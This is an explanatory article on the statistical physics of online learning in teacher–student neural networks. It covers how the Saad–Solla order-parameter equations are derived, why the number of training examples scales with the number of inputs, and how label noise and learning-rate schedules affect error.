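# Continuous-time limits of online learning: how the number of training examples scales with the number of weights

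## Online learning and the teacher–student model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct answers. Online learning does this one example at a time. It draws an example at random, adjusts the weights slightly and discards the example, so the weights follow a random path. In a network with very many inputs, most of this randomness cancels out, and the error follows a nearly smooth curve that a small set of differential equations can predict. That curve is a continuous-time limit of online learning. Time here is the number of examples divided by some measure of the network's size, and much of the theory concerns which divisor is right.

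### One fresh example per step

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which in this field is usually half the squared difference between the network's output and the correct output, or label. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Plain gradient descent averages the gradient over the whole training set before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient from a single example or a small random batch, so each step takes far less computation but has random error. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

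Online learning, which recent papers often call one-pass SGD, is a strict form of this in which every update uses one new example that is never used again. The number of steps therefore equals the number of examples, μ, so how long the network must train is also how much data it needs. When training reuses data, the number of steps exceeds the number of examples. For instance, a hundred passes through 10,000 examples make a million single-example steps. That case needs more complex mathematics, which Heimel and Coolen (2001), in *Supervised learning with restricted training sets*, borrowed from the theory of disordered magnets.

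Real training seldom meets the condition exactly. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) regard it as only an approximation for image classification, where training reuses the same images repeatedly, but as close to current practice for large language models, which use most of their inputs only once or twice. The similarity is mostly limited to how the data are used, because language models train with large batches and more elaborate update rules than SGD.

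The weights at step μ depend only on earlier examples, so the new input is statistically independent of them. Hara and Okada point out in *Ensemble learning of linear perceptrons; Online learning theory* that this independence makes the analysis easier. Without it, one would have to account for how the weights already depended on each input.

The training error is the average score over the examples in the training set, and the generalization error is the expected score on a new example from the same distribution. The generalization error is what ultimately matters, because a network can reach zero training error by memorizing and still do badly on new examples. In online learning, the score on each incoming example before the update is an unbiased estimate of the generalization error, because the example is independent of all earlier updates. Mace and Coolen note in their late-1990s review,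 *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, that the two errors coincide for "complete" training sets, in which the number of examples per weight goes to infinity as the network grows.

### Teacher and student

Nobody can calculate the generalization error for photographs or English text, because nobody has a formula for the distribution they come from. Theorists therefore define the data source themselves. A fixed network, the teacher, produces the labels, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels with no other access to the teacher's weights. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* credits the framework to the physicist Elizabeth Gardner.

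Most later work builds on the version in Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. An input ξ is a list of N independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, which are Gaussian in the standard case. The teacher has M hidden units between input and output. Hidden unit n has its own list of N weights, Bₙ, computes the weighted sum yₙ = Bₙ·ξ, and applies a fixed activation function g to it. The label is the sum of the results over all M units. The student has the same design with K hidden units, weight vectors J₁ to J_K, and weighted sums xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ. Saad and Solla set g to the error function erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

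Training changes only the weights between the inputs and the hidden units, so the student has KN adjustable weights. The weights from the hidden units to the output are all fixed at one. Physicists call this network a soft committee machine because its output is something like a tally of the hidden units' votes. The student can copy the teacher exactly when K = M, but not when K < M. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) focused on K > M, where the student has more hidden units than it needs. They also trained the output weights and added random noise to the labels.

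One training step changes the weight vector of each hidden unit of the student as follows:

Jᵢ(μ+1) = Jᵢ(μ) + (η/N) δᵢ ξ, with δᵢ = g′(xᵢ) × [label − student's output]

Each update moves a unit's weights along the input vector ξ. The size of the move depends on the output error and on g′(xᵢ), the slope of the activation function at the unit's current value, so the weights hardly change where the function is flat.

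The factor 1/N in the weight update determines how the number of examples needed for learning scales with N. The input ξ has N components of typical size one, so its squared length is close to N. If the student received the same example again straight after the update, its weighted sum xᵢ would have shifted by about (η/N) δᵢ × N = ηδᵢ, a sizeable correction that does not depend on N. Without the factor 1/N, this shift would grow with the number of inputs, and training would diverge for large N. Along a teacher vector Bₙ of length one, the same update moves the weights by only (η/N) δᵢ yₙ, which is of order 1/N. A single example therefore changes the student's response to that example substantially, but the student's resemblance to the teacher changes noticeably only after a number of examples proportional to N.

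This rule appears in several forms that are equivalent after rescaling. Goldt and colleagues give each weight a typical size of one and divide by √N inside the network, while Hara and Okada shrink the inputs instead. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a study of small networks that learn from the outputs of larger ones, still uses the form with η/N, along with the matching time variable α = μ/N.

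### Why a few numbers fix the error

The student may have millions of weights, but its generalization error depends on only a few combinations of them. The simplest case shows why. Let student and teacher each have one unit and no activation curve, so that their outputs are x = J·ξ and y = B·ξ. Writing ⟨…⟩ for the average over all possible inputs, the generalization error is

ε = ½⟨(x − y)²⟩ = ½(⟨x²⟩ − 2⟨xy⟩ + ⟨y²⟩)

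Take the middle term. Multiplied out, ⟨xy⟩ is a sum over all pairs of inputs r and s of JᵣBₛ⟨ξᵣξₛ⟩. The inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, so ⟨ξᵣξₛ⟩ equals one when r and s are the same input and zero otherwise. All the cross terms vanish, and what remains is the sum of JᵣBᵣ, the inner product J·B. Call it R. By the same argument ⟨x²⟩ = J·J, which is Q, and ⟨y²⟩ = B·B, which is one if the teacher's weight vector has length one. Hence

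ε = ½(Q − 2R + 1)

Two students with the same R and Q have the same error, even if their weights are very different. A student with all weights at zero has Q = R = 0 and error ½. A student with a random weight vector of length one has Q = 1 and, when N is large, R close to zero. Its error is about 1, which is worse than always outputting zero. With Q = 1 and R = 0.9 the error is 0.1, and it reaches zero only when J = B. Hara and Okada write the same formula in terms of the length of the student's vector and the cosine of its angle to the teacher's.

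R and Q are the order parameters of the problem. The term comes from physics, where it denotes a large-scale quantity that summarises the state of a system with very many parts. For networks with hidden layers there is one Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ for each pair of student and teacher units, and one Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ for each pair of student units. The teacher's own overlaps, Tₙₘ = Bₙ·Bₘ, never change. For the erf activation, Saad and Solla give the error in closed form:

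ε = (1/π) { Σᵢₖ arcsin[Qᵢₖ / √((1+Qᵢᵢ)(1+Qₖₖ))] + Σₙₘ arcsin[Tₙₘ / √((1+Tₙₙ)(1+Tₘₘ))] − 2 Σᵢₙ arcsin[Rᵢₙ / √((1+Qᵢᵢ)(1+Tₙₙ))] }

In one of Goldt and colleagues' simulations, the student and teacher each had 784 inputs and four hidden units. The student had 3,136 adjustable weights, but R had only 16 values and Q only 10 distinct values.

The assumption of Gaussian inputs matters more here than it did for one linear unit, where the calculation used only the variance of the inputs. With a curved activation, the error depends on the whole joint distribution of the sums x and y. If the inputs are Gaussian, this distribution is Gaussian too, and its variances and covariances, which are the overlaps, determine it completely. By the central limit theorem, other independent inputs give nearly the same result if each unit spreads its weight over many of them. Mace and Coolen point out that this can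 fail, and the simplest example is a student that puts all its weight on a single input. The number of overlaps also stays small only if K is small. Zhou and colleagues study networks whose width grows in proportion to N, so the number of overlaps goes to infinity.

### Origins

Following overlaps instead of weights is an idea from statistical physics, which describes a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than by its individual molecules. Around 1990 physicists began to treat the perceptron this way. A perceptron has a single layer of weights and a yes-or-no output, and its error depends only on the angle between student and teacher. Mace and Coolen trace an early form of the method to a 1990 paper by Kinzel and Ruján. In 1992 Kinouchi and Caticha used it to look for the fastest possible learning rules, and Biehl and Schwarze applied it to a teacher that changes over time. In *Learning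 by on-line gradient descent* (1995), Biehl and Schwarze derived equations for a single unit with a smooth activation and then for networks with a hidden layer. They found that the single unit can no longer learn perfectly once the learning rate exceeds a critical value. Saad and Solla's equations, also from 1995, covered any fixed K and M. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) credits these papers, together with one by Riegler and Biehl, as the pioneering work on online SGD through low-dimensional equations.

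### Limits, differential equations and gradient flow

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate at which a quantity changes as a function of its present value, so a starting point determines the whole later curve. Hara and Okada's linear student is a simple example. If η = 1 and the student starts with length one and no overlap with the teacher, the overlap R obeys dR/dα = 1 − R, where α = μ/N is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs. The solution is R = 1 − e^(−α), and the error is e^(−α). The error falls from 1 to about 0.37 after N examples and to about 0.05 after 3N. Hara and Okada's simulations agreed with the formula.

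Any actual student follows this equation only approximately. Its overlap changes in small random jumps, one per example, and two runs with different examples give different paths. The equation describes the limit N → ∞ with α held fixed, and the scatter between runs at the same α shrinks towards zero as N grows. Mace and Coolen show this in simulations of the perceptron rule from random starting weights, where fluctuations in the cosine of the angle between student and teacher, plotted against rescaled time, faded as N grew. Biehl, Caticha and Riegler (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning*, base their whole approach on this behaviour, since it lets them average over the random order of the training data and still describe a typical run.

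Gradient flow, a different smooth curve, comes up just as often. It is the ODE in which the weights move continuously down the gradient of the expected error. It has no sampling noise because it averages over all possible examples instead of using a single example in each step.

The two curves can differ a good deal. For the linear student above, gradient flow at the same learning rate would reduce the error to about 0.14 after N examples, while online learning reduces it only to 0.37. Both curves are smooth, but only the online learning curve describes what a large network does at η = 1. So it matters how many examples make one unit of learning time. That unit might be the number of inputs N, the number of weights KN, or something larger that depends on η. It is just as important to know when a smooth curve accurately describes the random process of training a finite network once on a single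 sequence of examples.

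## Deriving a continuous time from single-example updates

In online learning, the update rule specifies how one example changes every weight. Physicists turn this rule into a smooth curve by rewriting it in terms of the overlaps R and Q, averaging over the newest example, and letting the number of inputs N go to infinity. Saad and Solla (1995) gave this derivation in a few lines. Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, spelled out the steps for networks whose data or target change during training. They applied them to soft committee machines and to Learning Vector Quantization, a method that classifies an input by the nearest of a few stored prototype vectors.

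### From weights to overlaps

An update changes the weight vector of hidden unit i from Jᵢ to Jᵢ + (η/N) δᵢ ξ, where ξ is the new input and δᵢ is the output error times the slope of the activation function. The inner product with a teacher vector Bₙ gives the change in one student–teacher overlap:

ΔRᵢₙ = (η/N) δᵢ yₙ

because Bₙ·ξ is the teacher's weighted sum yₙ. The student–student overlap Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ changes through both of its factors. Multiplying out the two updated vectors gives

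ΔQᵢₖ = (η/N)(δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ) + (η²/N²) δᵢδₖ (ξ·ξ)

Both equations are exact for any N. The last term has a factor of 1/N² where the others have 1/N, but it also contains ξ·ξ, the squared length of the input, which is close to N. For Gaussian inputs, ξ·ξ typically deviates from N by √(2N), which is 4.5% of N when N = 1,000 and 0.45% when N = 100,000. One factor of N therefore cancels, leaving (η²/N) δᵢδₖ, which is of the same order as the other terms.

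The input vector has length √N, but its component along any particular weight vector is only of order one, so nearly all of the update is perpendicular to the teacher's weights and the student's present weights. One update moves Jᵢ about η|δᵢ|/√N. The perpendicular parts of successive updates are also nearly perpendicular to each other, so their squared lengths add up. After N examples the total is about N × η²δᵢ²/N = η²δᵢ², which does not shrink as N grows. This motion leaves R unchanged because it has no component along the teacher, but it changes Q because it lengthens the student's vectors.

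Averaging the gradient over all possible inputs before each step would cancel the sideways motion and remove the η² term. This variance term is the difference between online learning and gradient flow. Saad and Solla saw its effect in their equations for three student and three teacher units at η = 0.1. Early in training, the student's vectors were longer than a calculation without the η² term predicts. The excess in squared length equaled the squared length of the component outside the span of the teacher's vectors.

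### Averaging over the newest example

The right-hand sides still depend on the random input ξ, but only through its length and the weighted sums x₁ to x_K and y₁ to y_M. For a new input, these sums are jointly Gaussian, with the overlaps as their covariances, as in the generalization error.

The average of δᵢyₙ over the next input therefore depends only on the current values of R and Q and on the fixed teacher overlaps T, as do the averages in the equation for Q. The expected change in R and Q from the next example is the same for two students with equal overlaps, even if their weights are very different. The overlaps form a closed system, so there is no need to track the individual weights.

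Each average over N inputs also simplifies to an integral over a few Gaussian variables. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial lists the types of integral that occur, and none involves more than four variables. The four-variable type comes from δᵢδₖ, which multiplies two slopes by two outputs. For the erf activation, all of these integrals have closed forms.

When the inputs are not Gaussian, the sums can fail to be Gaussian even if no single input carries all the weight. Mace and Coolen give two examples with inputs that are all +1 or −1. If the weight on input k falls off as e^(−k), or as k^(−γ) with γ above ½, the first few inputs dominate the sum, and its distribution is not Gaussian however large N is. They expect such weight vectors to be rare, because random ones avoid the problem with probability one.

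### From random steps to differential equations

Averaging gives the mean change per example, which is of order 1/N, but the actual change differs from it by a random amount of the same order. This randomness can be ignored when N is large because it accumulates more slowly than the mean. Over N examples, the mean changes add up to something of order one. The random parts have mean zero whatever happened before, so they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about √N × 1/N = 1/√N, which is on the order of 1% at N = 10,000. The order parameters are then self-averaging, which means that one long run follows the average over all runs.

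Hara and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Through Simple Perceptron Learning with a Margin*, describe this derivation for a perceptron that changes its weights only after some of the examples. After m examples there are 2^m possible histories of updating or not updating, too many to follow. But in their scaling the weight vector has length of order √N and each input has length one, so it takes many inputs to lengthen the vector noticeably. Over that many inputs, only their statistics matter.

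Mace and Coolen show the cancellation more explicitly by adding up ℓ consecutive updates, where ℓ is large but much smaller than N. R and Q hardly change during such a block, so the ℓ examples act like repeated draws under the same conditions, and their mean effect approaches its expected value. Formally, N goes to infinity first and ℓ afterwards. They admit that one step, computing each student sum J·ξ with the weights from the start of the block, is "not entirely satisfactory". Each weight has moved by only about 1/N since then, but the sum contains N such shifts. Using the old weights is therefore valid only in a probabilistic sense, when the shifts cancel.

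The last step is to divide by 1/N. If α = μ/N, one example advances α by 1/N, so N × ΔR is the change in R per unit of α. As N goes to infinity, 1/N becomes an infinitesimal interval and the ratios become derivatives:

dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢxₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

These are Saad and Solla's equations. When the student and teacher each have two hidden units, there are seven of them, four for R and three for Q, regardless of the number of inputs. A computer solves them numerically from given starting values, and the formula for the generalization error then gives the learning curve.

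### Why examples go with weights

Straat and colleagues consider it natural for the number of examples to grow in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters. One reason is that each example provides one label, which for a linear teacher gives one linear equation in N unknown weights. N examples with Gaussian inputs therefore determine the teacher, whereas with fewer than N, infinitely many teachers fit all the labels.

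Counting sets a minimum for any method. It does not show that online learning, which uses one equation at a time and then discards it, also needs a number of examples proportional to N. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, separated the update of a single weight into signal and noise. If dⱼ is the error in weight j, one example changes it by

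−(η/N) (dⱼξⱼ² + ξⱼ × the sum of dₖξₖ over all other inputs k)

The first part, the signal, always reduces the error. The second part, the noise, adds the errors of the other N − 1 weights with random signs. If all the errors are of similar size, the noise is typically about √N times larger than the signal. Over μ examples the signal grows in proportion to μ and the noise only in proportion to √μ, so the signal matches the noise after about N examples.

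Yes-or-no labels weaken the signal in much the same way. Goldt and Seifert (2017), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, studied a teacher that outputs only the sign of its weighted sum. One input contributes a term of order one to that sum, while all the others together contribute a term of order √N. The label therefore matches the sign of a given input's contribution only slightly more than half the time. For a teacher weight of typical size, they match about 54% of the time at N = 100 and 50.4% at N = 10,000. Goldt and Seifert conclude that scaling time with N simply means showing the network more examples to make up for the weaker signal in each.

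One example changes the order parameters by only about 1/N, so the limit depends on how fast the number of examples grows with N. If it grows as √N, a network with a million inputs gets a thousand examples, so α is 0.001 and the order parameters change by roughly a thousandth. In the limit they stay at their initial values and the learning curve is flat.

If the number of examples grows as N^1.5, the same network gets a billion examples, and α is 1,000. By then the equations have normally reached a fixed point, where the right-hand sides are zero, so the curve is flat again, this time at the final error. The curve shows learning in progress only when the number of examples is proportional to N. This rule assumes that η does not shrink with N and that training does not begin right next to a fixed point, where the first visible movement can take longer.

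How the number of examples scales with the number of weights depends on how much information each update uses. The network of Werfel and colleagues has N inputs and P output units, so it has PN weights, but it needs only about N examples because each one provides P numbers. They also analysed weight perturbation, a rule that changes all the weights at random, keeps the change if the error falls and reverses it otherwise. Because the only feedback is one number for all the weights, a single output unit needs about N² examples even at the best learning rate.

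Training on small batches takes about the same number of examples as training on one example at a time. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, calculated the expected error of a linear model with N weights that averages the gradient over m fresh examples per step. With inputs that vary equally in all directions and the best learning rate for each m, the error after t steps falls roughly as e^(−tm/N), provided m is much smaller than N. The product tm is the number of examples, so one step on a batch of ten reduces the error about as much as ten single-example steps.

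A soft committee machine has KN weights but gets only one label per example. If K stays fixed while N grows, KN and N differ only by a constant factor, so the limit is the same whether time is measured in units of N or KN examples. The number of examples the network needs, as a multiple of N, still depends on K.

### Weight decay and moving targets

Anything else that happens once per example must also scale as 1/N. Weight decay, for instance, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one before each update, so that the network gradually forgets old examples. Straat and colleagues use the factor 1 − γ/N. Over αN examples these factors multiply to (1 − γ/N)^(αN), which tends to e^(−γα) as N grows.

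If weight decay per example did not scale as 1/N, it would either dominate or vanish as N grows. With γ = 0.05 and N = 100, a decay factor of 1 − γ/N per example leaves about 95% of a starting weight after 100 examples. A factor of 0.95 leaves 0.6%, and in larger networks the starting weights would decay away within a vanishing fraction of a unit of α. A factor of 1 − γ/N² leaves 99.95%, and the effect disappears in the limit.

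The same scaling applies when the target changes during training. Straat and colleagues move the teacher's vectors slightly in a random direction with every example, keeping their length at one. The inner product of a teacher vector with its previous version is 1 − ν/N, where ν is the strength of the drift, so after αN examples the overlap with the original vector is e^(−να). Each displacement has length √(2ν/N), which is of order 1/√N like the student's sideways step, so teacher and student move at comparable speeds.

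With both weight decay and teacher drift, the equation for dRᵢₙ/dα gains the term −(ν + γ)Rᵢₙ, and the equation for dQᵢₖ/dα gains −2γQᵢₖ. The factor of two appears because decay shrinks both vectors in the product Jᵢ·Jₖ. Drift adds no term to the second equation because moving the teacher does not change the student's weights.

The equations can include gradual changes in the data if these also take place over a number of examples proportional to N. In one of Straat and colleagues' tests of the prototype method, the share of examples from one of two classes rose slowly from half to 80% at α = 200, which is 20,000 examples at N = 100. Their simulations at this fairly small N agreed closely with the differential equations.

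### The linear student in full

For a student with one linear unit and labels without noise, every step has a simple closed form. Here δ is just y − x, so the averages follow directly from the covariances: ⟨δy⟩ = 1 − R, ⟨δx⟩ = R − Q, and ⟨δ²⟩ = Q − 2R + 1. The last of these is the squared distance between the student's weight vector and the teacher's. Call it E. It is twice the generalization error. The differential equations become

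dR/dα = η(1 − R)

dQ/dα = 2η(R − Q) + η²E

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives

dE/dα = −(2η − η²)E

The solution is E(α) = E(0) e^(−(2η − η²)α). Gradient flow would give the rate 2η, and the variance term takes η² away from it. The effect is small at low learning rates and disastrous at high ones, as the fraction of E that remains after N examples shows:

| Learning rate η | Online learning | Gradient flow |
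|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.827 | 0.819 |
| 0.5 | 0.472 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| 1.5 | 0.472 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 2.5 | 3.49 | 0.007 |

The rate 2η − η² equals 1 − (1 − η)², so learning is fastest at η = 1 and equally fast at values of η equally far above and below 1. At η = 2 the student makes no progress, and above 2 the distance grows exponentially. Miyoshi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, found the same limit of 2 for a linear student that learns from several imperfect teachers, and they explain it geometrically. After an update, the student's error on that same example is (1 − η) times its previous value. At η = 1 the student fits the example exactly and can learn nothing more from it. Below 1 the correction falls short, and at 2 the student overshoots to an equally large error on the other side.

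This also explains the number 0.368, which is 1/e. At η = 1, each update removes the part of the weight error that lies along the input, which for a random input is on average 1/N of E. After N examples, a fraction (1 − 1/N)^N remains, which approaches 1/e. Solving the equations from the same N examples together would determine the teacher exactly. Online learning cannot do this because each update somewhat worsens the fit to earlier examples, which the student never sees again.

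For Gaussian inputs the average over runs has an exact formula at any N, which Werfel and colleagues derived. With the learning rate written as η/N, the average of E after μ examples is

⟨E⟩ = (1 − 2η/N + (N + 2)η²/N²)^μ × E(0)

The formula contains N + 2 instead of N because inputs with a large component along the weight error are also slightly longer than average. At η = 1, the fraction that remains after N examples is 0.434 for N = 10, 0.374 for N = 100 and 0.368 for N = 1,000, so the limit is accurate to three digits at N = 1,000.

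*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (Valeyre, 2026) shows that the correction depends on the tails of the input distribution. Input vectors with entries of +1 and −1 all have a squared length of exactly N, so the extra 2 disappears. At N = 10 the remaining fraction is then 0.349, below the limit instead of above it.

In a small network the largest safe learning rate is also lower than 2. For Gaussian inputs it is 2N/(N + 2) by Valeyre's condition, which agrees with that of Werfel and colleagues. This is 1.67 for N = 10 and 1.996 for N = 1,000. A student with ten inputs and η = 1.8 therefore diverges on average, although it would learn according to the differential equation. Learning is fastest at half the largest safe rate, or 0.83 for ten inputs.

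These figures are averages over many runs, but in this case the spread between runs is also easy to calculate. Because the inputs have no preferred direction, the factor by which E changes at each step is independent of earlier steps, so the logarithm of E is a sum of independent random terms. At η = 1, a single run after N examples typically differs from the average by a relative amount of about √(2/N), or 14% for N = 100 and 4.5% for N = 1,000.

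When the teacher drifts and η = 1, the linear student's overlaps settle at R = 1/(1 + ν) and Q = 1, which gives E = 2ν/(1 + ν), or about 0.095 at ν = 0.05. Each example moves the teacher by a squared distance of 2ν/N, while the student's update removes about E/N, so the two balance when E is close to 2ν. More training does not reduce this error, and neither does a larger network, because student and teacher both move on the scale of N examples.

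### A random clock, and what averaging assumes

In the block argument, sending N to infinity both makes time continuous and removes the randomness. Mace and Coolen give a second derivation that separates these effects. Each update takes a random time instead of a fixed time 1/N, with the times distributed so that the number of updates by time t follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nt. The probability distribution of the weights then obeys a differential equation in t that is exact for every N.

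This method leaves the exact number of updates uncertain. At N = 10,000 and t = 1, the number is 10,000 give or take about 100, and this relative error of 1% shrinks as N grows. The large-N limit is taken only afterwards, for quantities such as R and Q to which all the weights contribute similarly. One update moves the weight vector by a distance of order 1/√N, and there are about N updates per unit of time. An expansion in powers of that distance therefore needs only its first two orders, since the third contributes about N × N^(−1.5) = 1/√N. This gives the same equations without the step in the block argument that bothered Mace and Coolen.

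The averaging argument establishes the mean change per example, and with it the 1/N scaling, but it does not prove that a single run follows the resulting curve. For the linear student this hardly affects the average curve, because the equations are linear in R and Q, and the averages of R and Q over many runs obey them up to corrections of order 1/N. With a curved activation function the right-hand sides are nonlinear. The average of a nonlinear function over many runs is not the function of the averages, so the equations are correct only if the runs agree with each other. This requires a separate proof, and Straat and colleagues rely on earlier mathematical work on self-averaging for it. The argument also keeps K, M and α fixed while N grows, so it does not apply to networks whose width increases with N or to training times that increase with N.

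The assumption that the inputs vary equally in all directions has the most direct effect on the number of examples. Valeyre shows that the stable step size depends on the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance in the strongest direction. This ratio equals N only when all directions have the same variance. If the variance in the i-th direction instead falls off as 1/i², the largest stable value of η/N is about 0.61 for any N above 100, compared with 0.002 at N = 1,000 when the variances are equal. The weakest directions still take very long to learn, because their signal is faint and a larger step would be unstable. At N = 1,000, the slowest part of the weight error needs more than 400,000 examples to shrink by a factor of e.

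The generalization error can nevertheless fall quickly, because the weakest directions contribute little to it. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's calculations with this kind of input, the error falls as a power of the number of examples and depends very little on N, so N is a poor unit of learning time for such data. They found a similar power law, rather than the e^(−t/N) decay that equal variances give, when they trained a linear model to tell handwritten eights from nines using 4,000 random features of each image.

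## Small learning rates: examples grow as one over the rate

The differential equations in α hold for any fixed learning rate, but a small rate slows learning. At η = 0.01, N examples reduce the linear student's squared distance from the teacher by only about 2%, so N examples is too short to be a convenient unit of time. Measuring time by the product of the learning rate and the number of examples avoids this problem and simplifies the equations.

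### Rescaled time

Let τ = ηα be the rescaled time. Dividing the equations for R and Q by η gives

dRᵢₙ/dτ = ⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dτ = ⟨δᵢxₖ⟩ + ⟨δₖxᵢ⟩ + η⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

The learning rate now appears only in front of the variance term. Straat and colleagues let η go to zero and α go to infinity while their product τ stays finite, so the variance term drops out. The number of examples is μ = τN/η, so halving the rate doubles the number of examples needed to reach the same point on the curve.

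The variance term vanishes as η goes to zero because the sideways motion adds up more slowly than the progress. Each example moves R by about η/N in a consistent direction, which adds up to order τ over τN/η examples. Each example also adds about η²δ²/N to the squared length of a weight vector, which adds up to only about ητδ² over the same number of examples.

Without their last term, the two equations above describe gradient flow. If each weight vector follows dJᵢ/dτ = ⟨δᵢξ⟩, which is minus the gradient of the generalization error, its inner products with Bₙ and Jₖ obey exactly these shortened equations. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023) identifies the small-rate limit with gradient flow for two-layer networks in general. Bordelon and Pehlevan reach the same limit for linear models by averaging each step over an ever larger batch of fresh examples,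 which also takes an unlimited number of examples.

For the linear student with exact labels, the equation for the squared distance E becomes dE/dτ = −(2 − η)E. The table shows how many examples it takes to cut E by a factor of e (to 37%). Its last column applies when the labels contain noise of variance σ².

| Learning rate η | Examples needed | Rescaled time needed | Final E with noisy labels |
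|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 1 | σ² |
| 0.1 | 5.3N | 0.526 | 0.053σ² |
| 0.01 | 50N | 0.503 | 0.0050σ² |
| 0.001 | 500N | 0.500 | 0.0005σ² |

Reducing η from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the number of examples needed by 5.3 rather than 10, because at η = 1 the variance term cancels half of the progress. Below η = 0.1, the number needed is very nearly proportional to 1/η.

### What the extra examples buy

With exact labels the extra examples buy nothing, since the linear student learns fastest at η = 1 and reaches zero error at any rate below 2. Noise in the labels changes this. Suppose each label is y + σz, where z is a fresh Gaussian random number with variance one. The noise is independent of the input, so the only average that changes is ⟨δ²⟩, which rises from E to E + σ². The equation becomes

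dE/dα = −(2η − η²)E + η²σ²

E now stops falling at a floor of ησ²/(2 − η), where each update adds as much error by fitting the noise as it removes by learning. If σ² = 1 and the student starts at E = 1, training at η = 1 does not reduce E. At small rates the floor is about ησ²/2, so lowering it tenfold requires a rate ten times smaller, and it then takes ten times as many examples to shrink the gap between E and the floor by a factor of e.

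*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) gives an exact recursion for the average error of a linear student with noisy labels. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, the error floor is ησ²/(2 − η(N+2)/N). With N = 10 inputs and η = 0.1, this is 0.0532σ², compared with 0.0526σ² in the limit of large N. Signal engineers know the limiting formula from adaptive filters, which adjust their weights online to cancel interference such as echoes. *A Novel Variable Step Size NLMS Algorithm* (2015) gives the ratio of excess error to noise for a standard filter as μ/(2 − μ), where μ is the step size.

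Networks with hidden units behave similarly. Goldt and colleagues found that when the student has more hidden units than a noisy teacher, the final error grows in proportion to η, the noise variance and the number of surplus units. Lowering the rate for wider students reduces this error, but they note that training then takes longer and uses more data. Even with η = 1/K, the final error rose with the number of surplus units before leveling off.

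Averaging the weights over many late steps also reduces the fluctuations without lowering the learning rate. For the linear student, the average converges exactly to the teacher's weights. In nonlinear problems, the average usually has a bias proportional to the learning rate, according to *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024), and more training does not remove it.

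### Lowering the rate during training

A large rate is best early on, when the student is far from the teacher, and a small one is best near the end. For the linear student the ideal compromise follows from one line of calculus. The right-hand side of the equation for E is −2ηE + η²(E + σ²), which is most negative at

η = E/(E + σ²)

With this rate, dE/dα = −E²/(E + σ²). Integrating from a starting value E₀ gives

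α = σ²/E − σ²/E₀ + ln(E₀/E)

While E is much larger than σ², the logarithm dominates and E falls exponentially, as it does without noise. Once E is much smaller than σ², the term σ²/E dominates, so E is close to σ²/α, which equals σ²N/μ. No other schedule does better, because at any E no other rate makes E fall faster.

Starting from E = 1 with σ² = 1, the formula gives E = 0.113 after 10N examples and 0.0104 after 100N. The best constant rate for a run of 100N examples is about 0.03, and it leaves E at 0.018.

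Late in training the ideal rate is about 1/α, so the actual step size η/N is about 1/μ. A running estimate that gives each new example this weight is the plain average of all the data so far. *No More Pesky Learning Rates* (Schaul, Zhang and LeCun, 2012) derives the same ratio, divided by the curvature of the loss, for a single weight with a noisy quadratic loss.

The greedy rate depends on E, which is unknown during training. *The High Line* (2024) derives this rate for high-dimensional problems and calls it impractical because it depends on the unknown optimum. Schaul and colleagues estimate it by comparing the square of the gradients' recent mean with the recent mean of their squares. The greedy rate is also not generally best for networks with several overlaps, where the fastest immediate gain can lead into a worse part of the curve. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*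 (2025) therefore treats η(α) as a control variable in the order-parameter equations and optimizes the whole schedule. These equations already agree closely with simulations at moderate N.

Most practical schedules fix the form in advance. With η = c/α, the linear student's error at late times is

E ≈ σ²/α × c²/(2c − 1), provided c is greater than ½

The best value is c = 1. Doubling c raises the error by a third, while c = 0.6 raises it by 80%. The formula fails when c is below ½ because the effect of the student's starting point decays too slowly, and E falls only as α^(−2c).

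Schaul and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a single weight with a noisy quadratic loss. A learning rate of 1/t at step t gave the best result, but 0.2/t was "catastrophic", even though it was very close to the ideal rate late in training. The same calculation with c = 0.2 predicts that the error falls as t^(−0.4), so 10,000 times as many steps reduce it only about 40-fold.

Learning rates that fall more slowly, as 1/α^p with p below one, have no critical constant. The effect of the student's starting point fades quickly, and the error then stays near the floor for the current rate, so it falls as 1/α^p. *Optimal learning rate schedules in high-dimensional non-convex optimization problems* (2022) describes the same trade-off for a quadratic basin, where the noise term limits the loss under any decay slower than 1/t.

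### Parameters over examples

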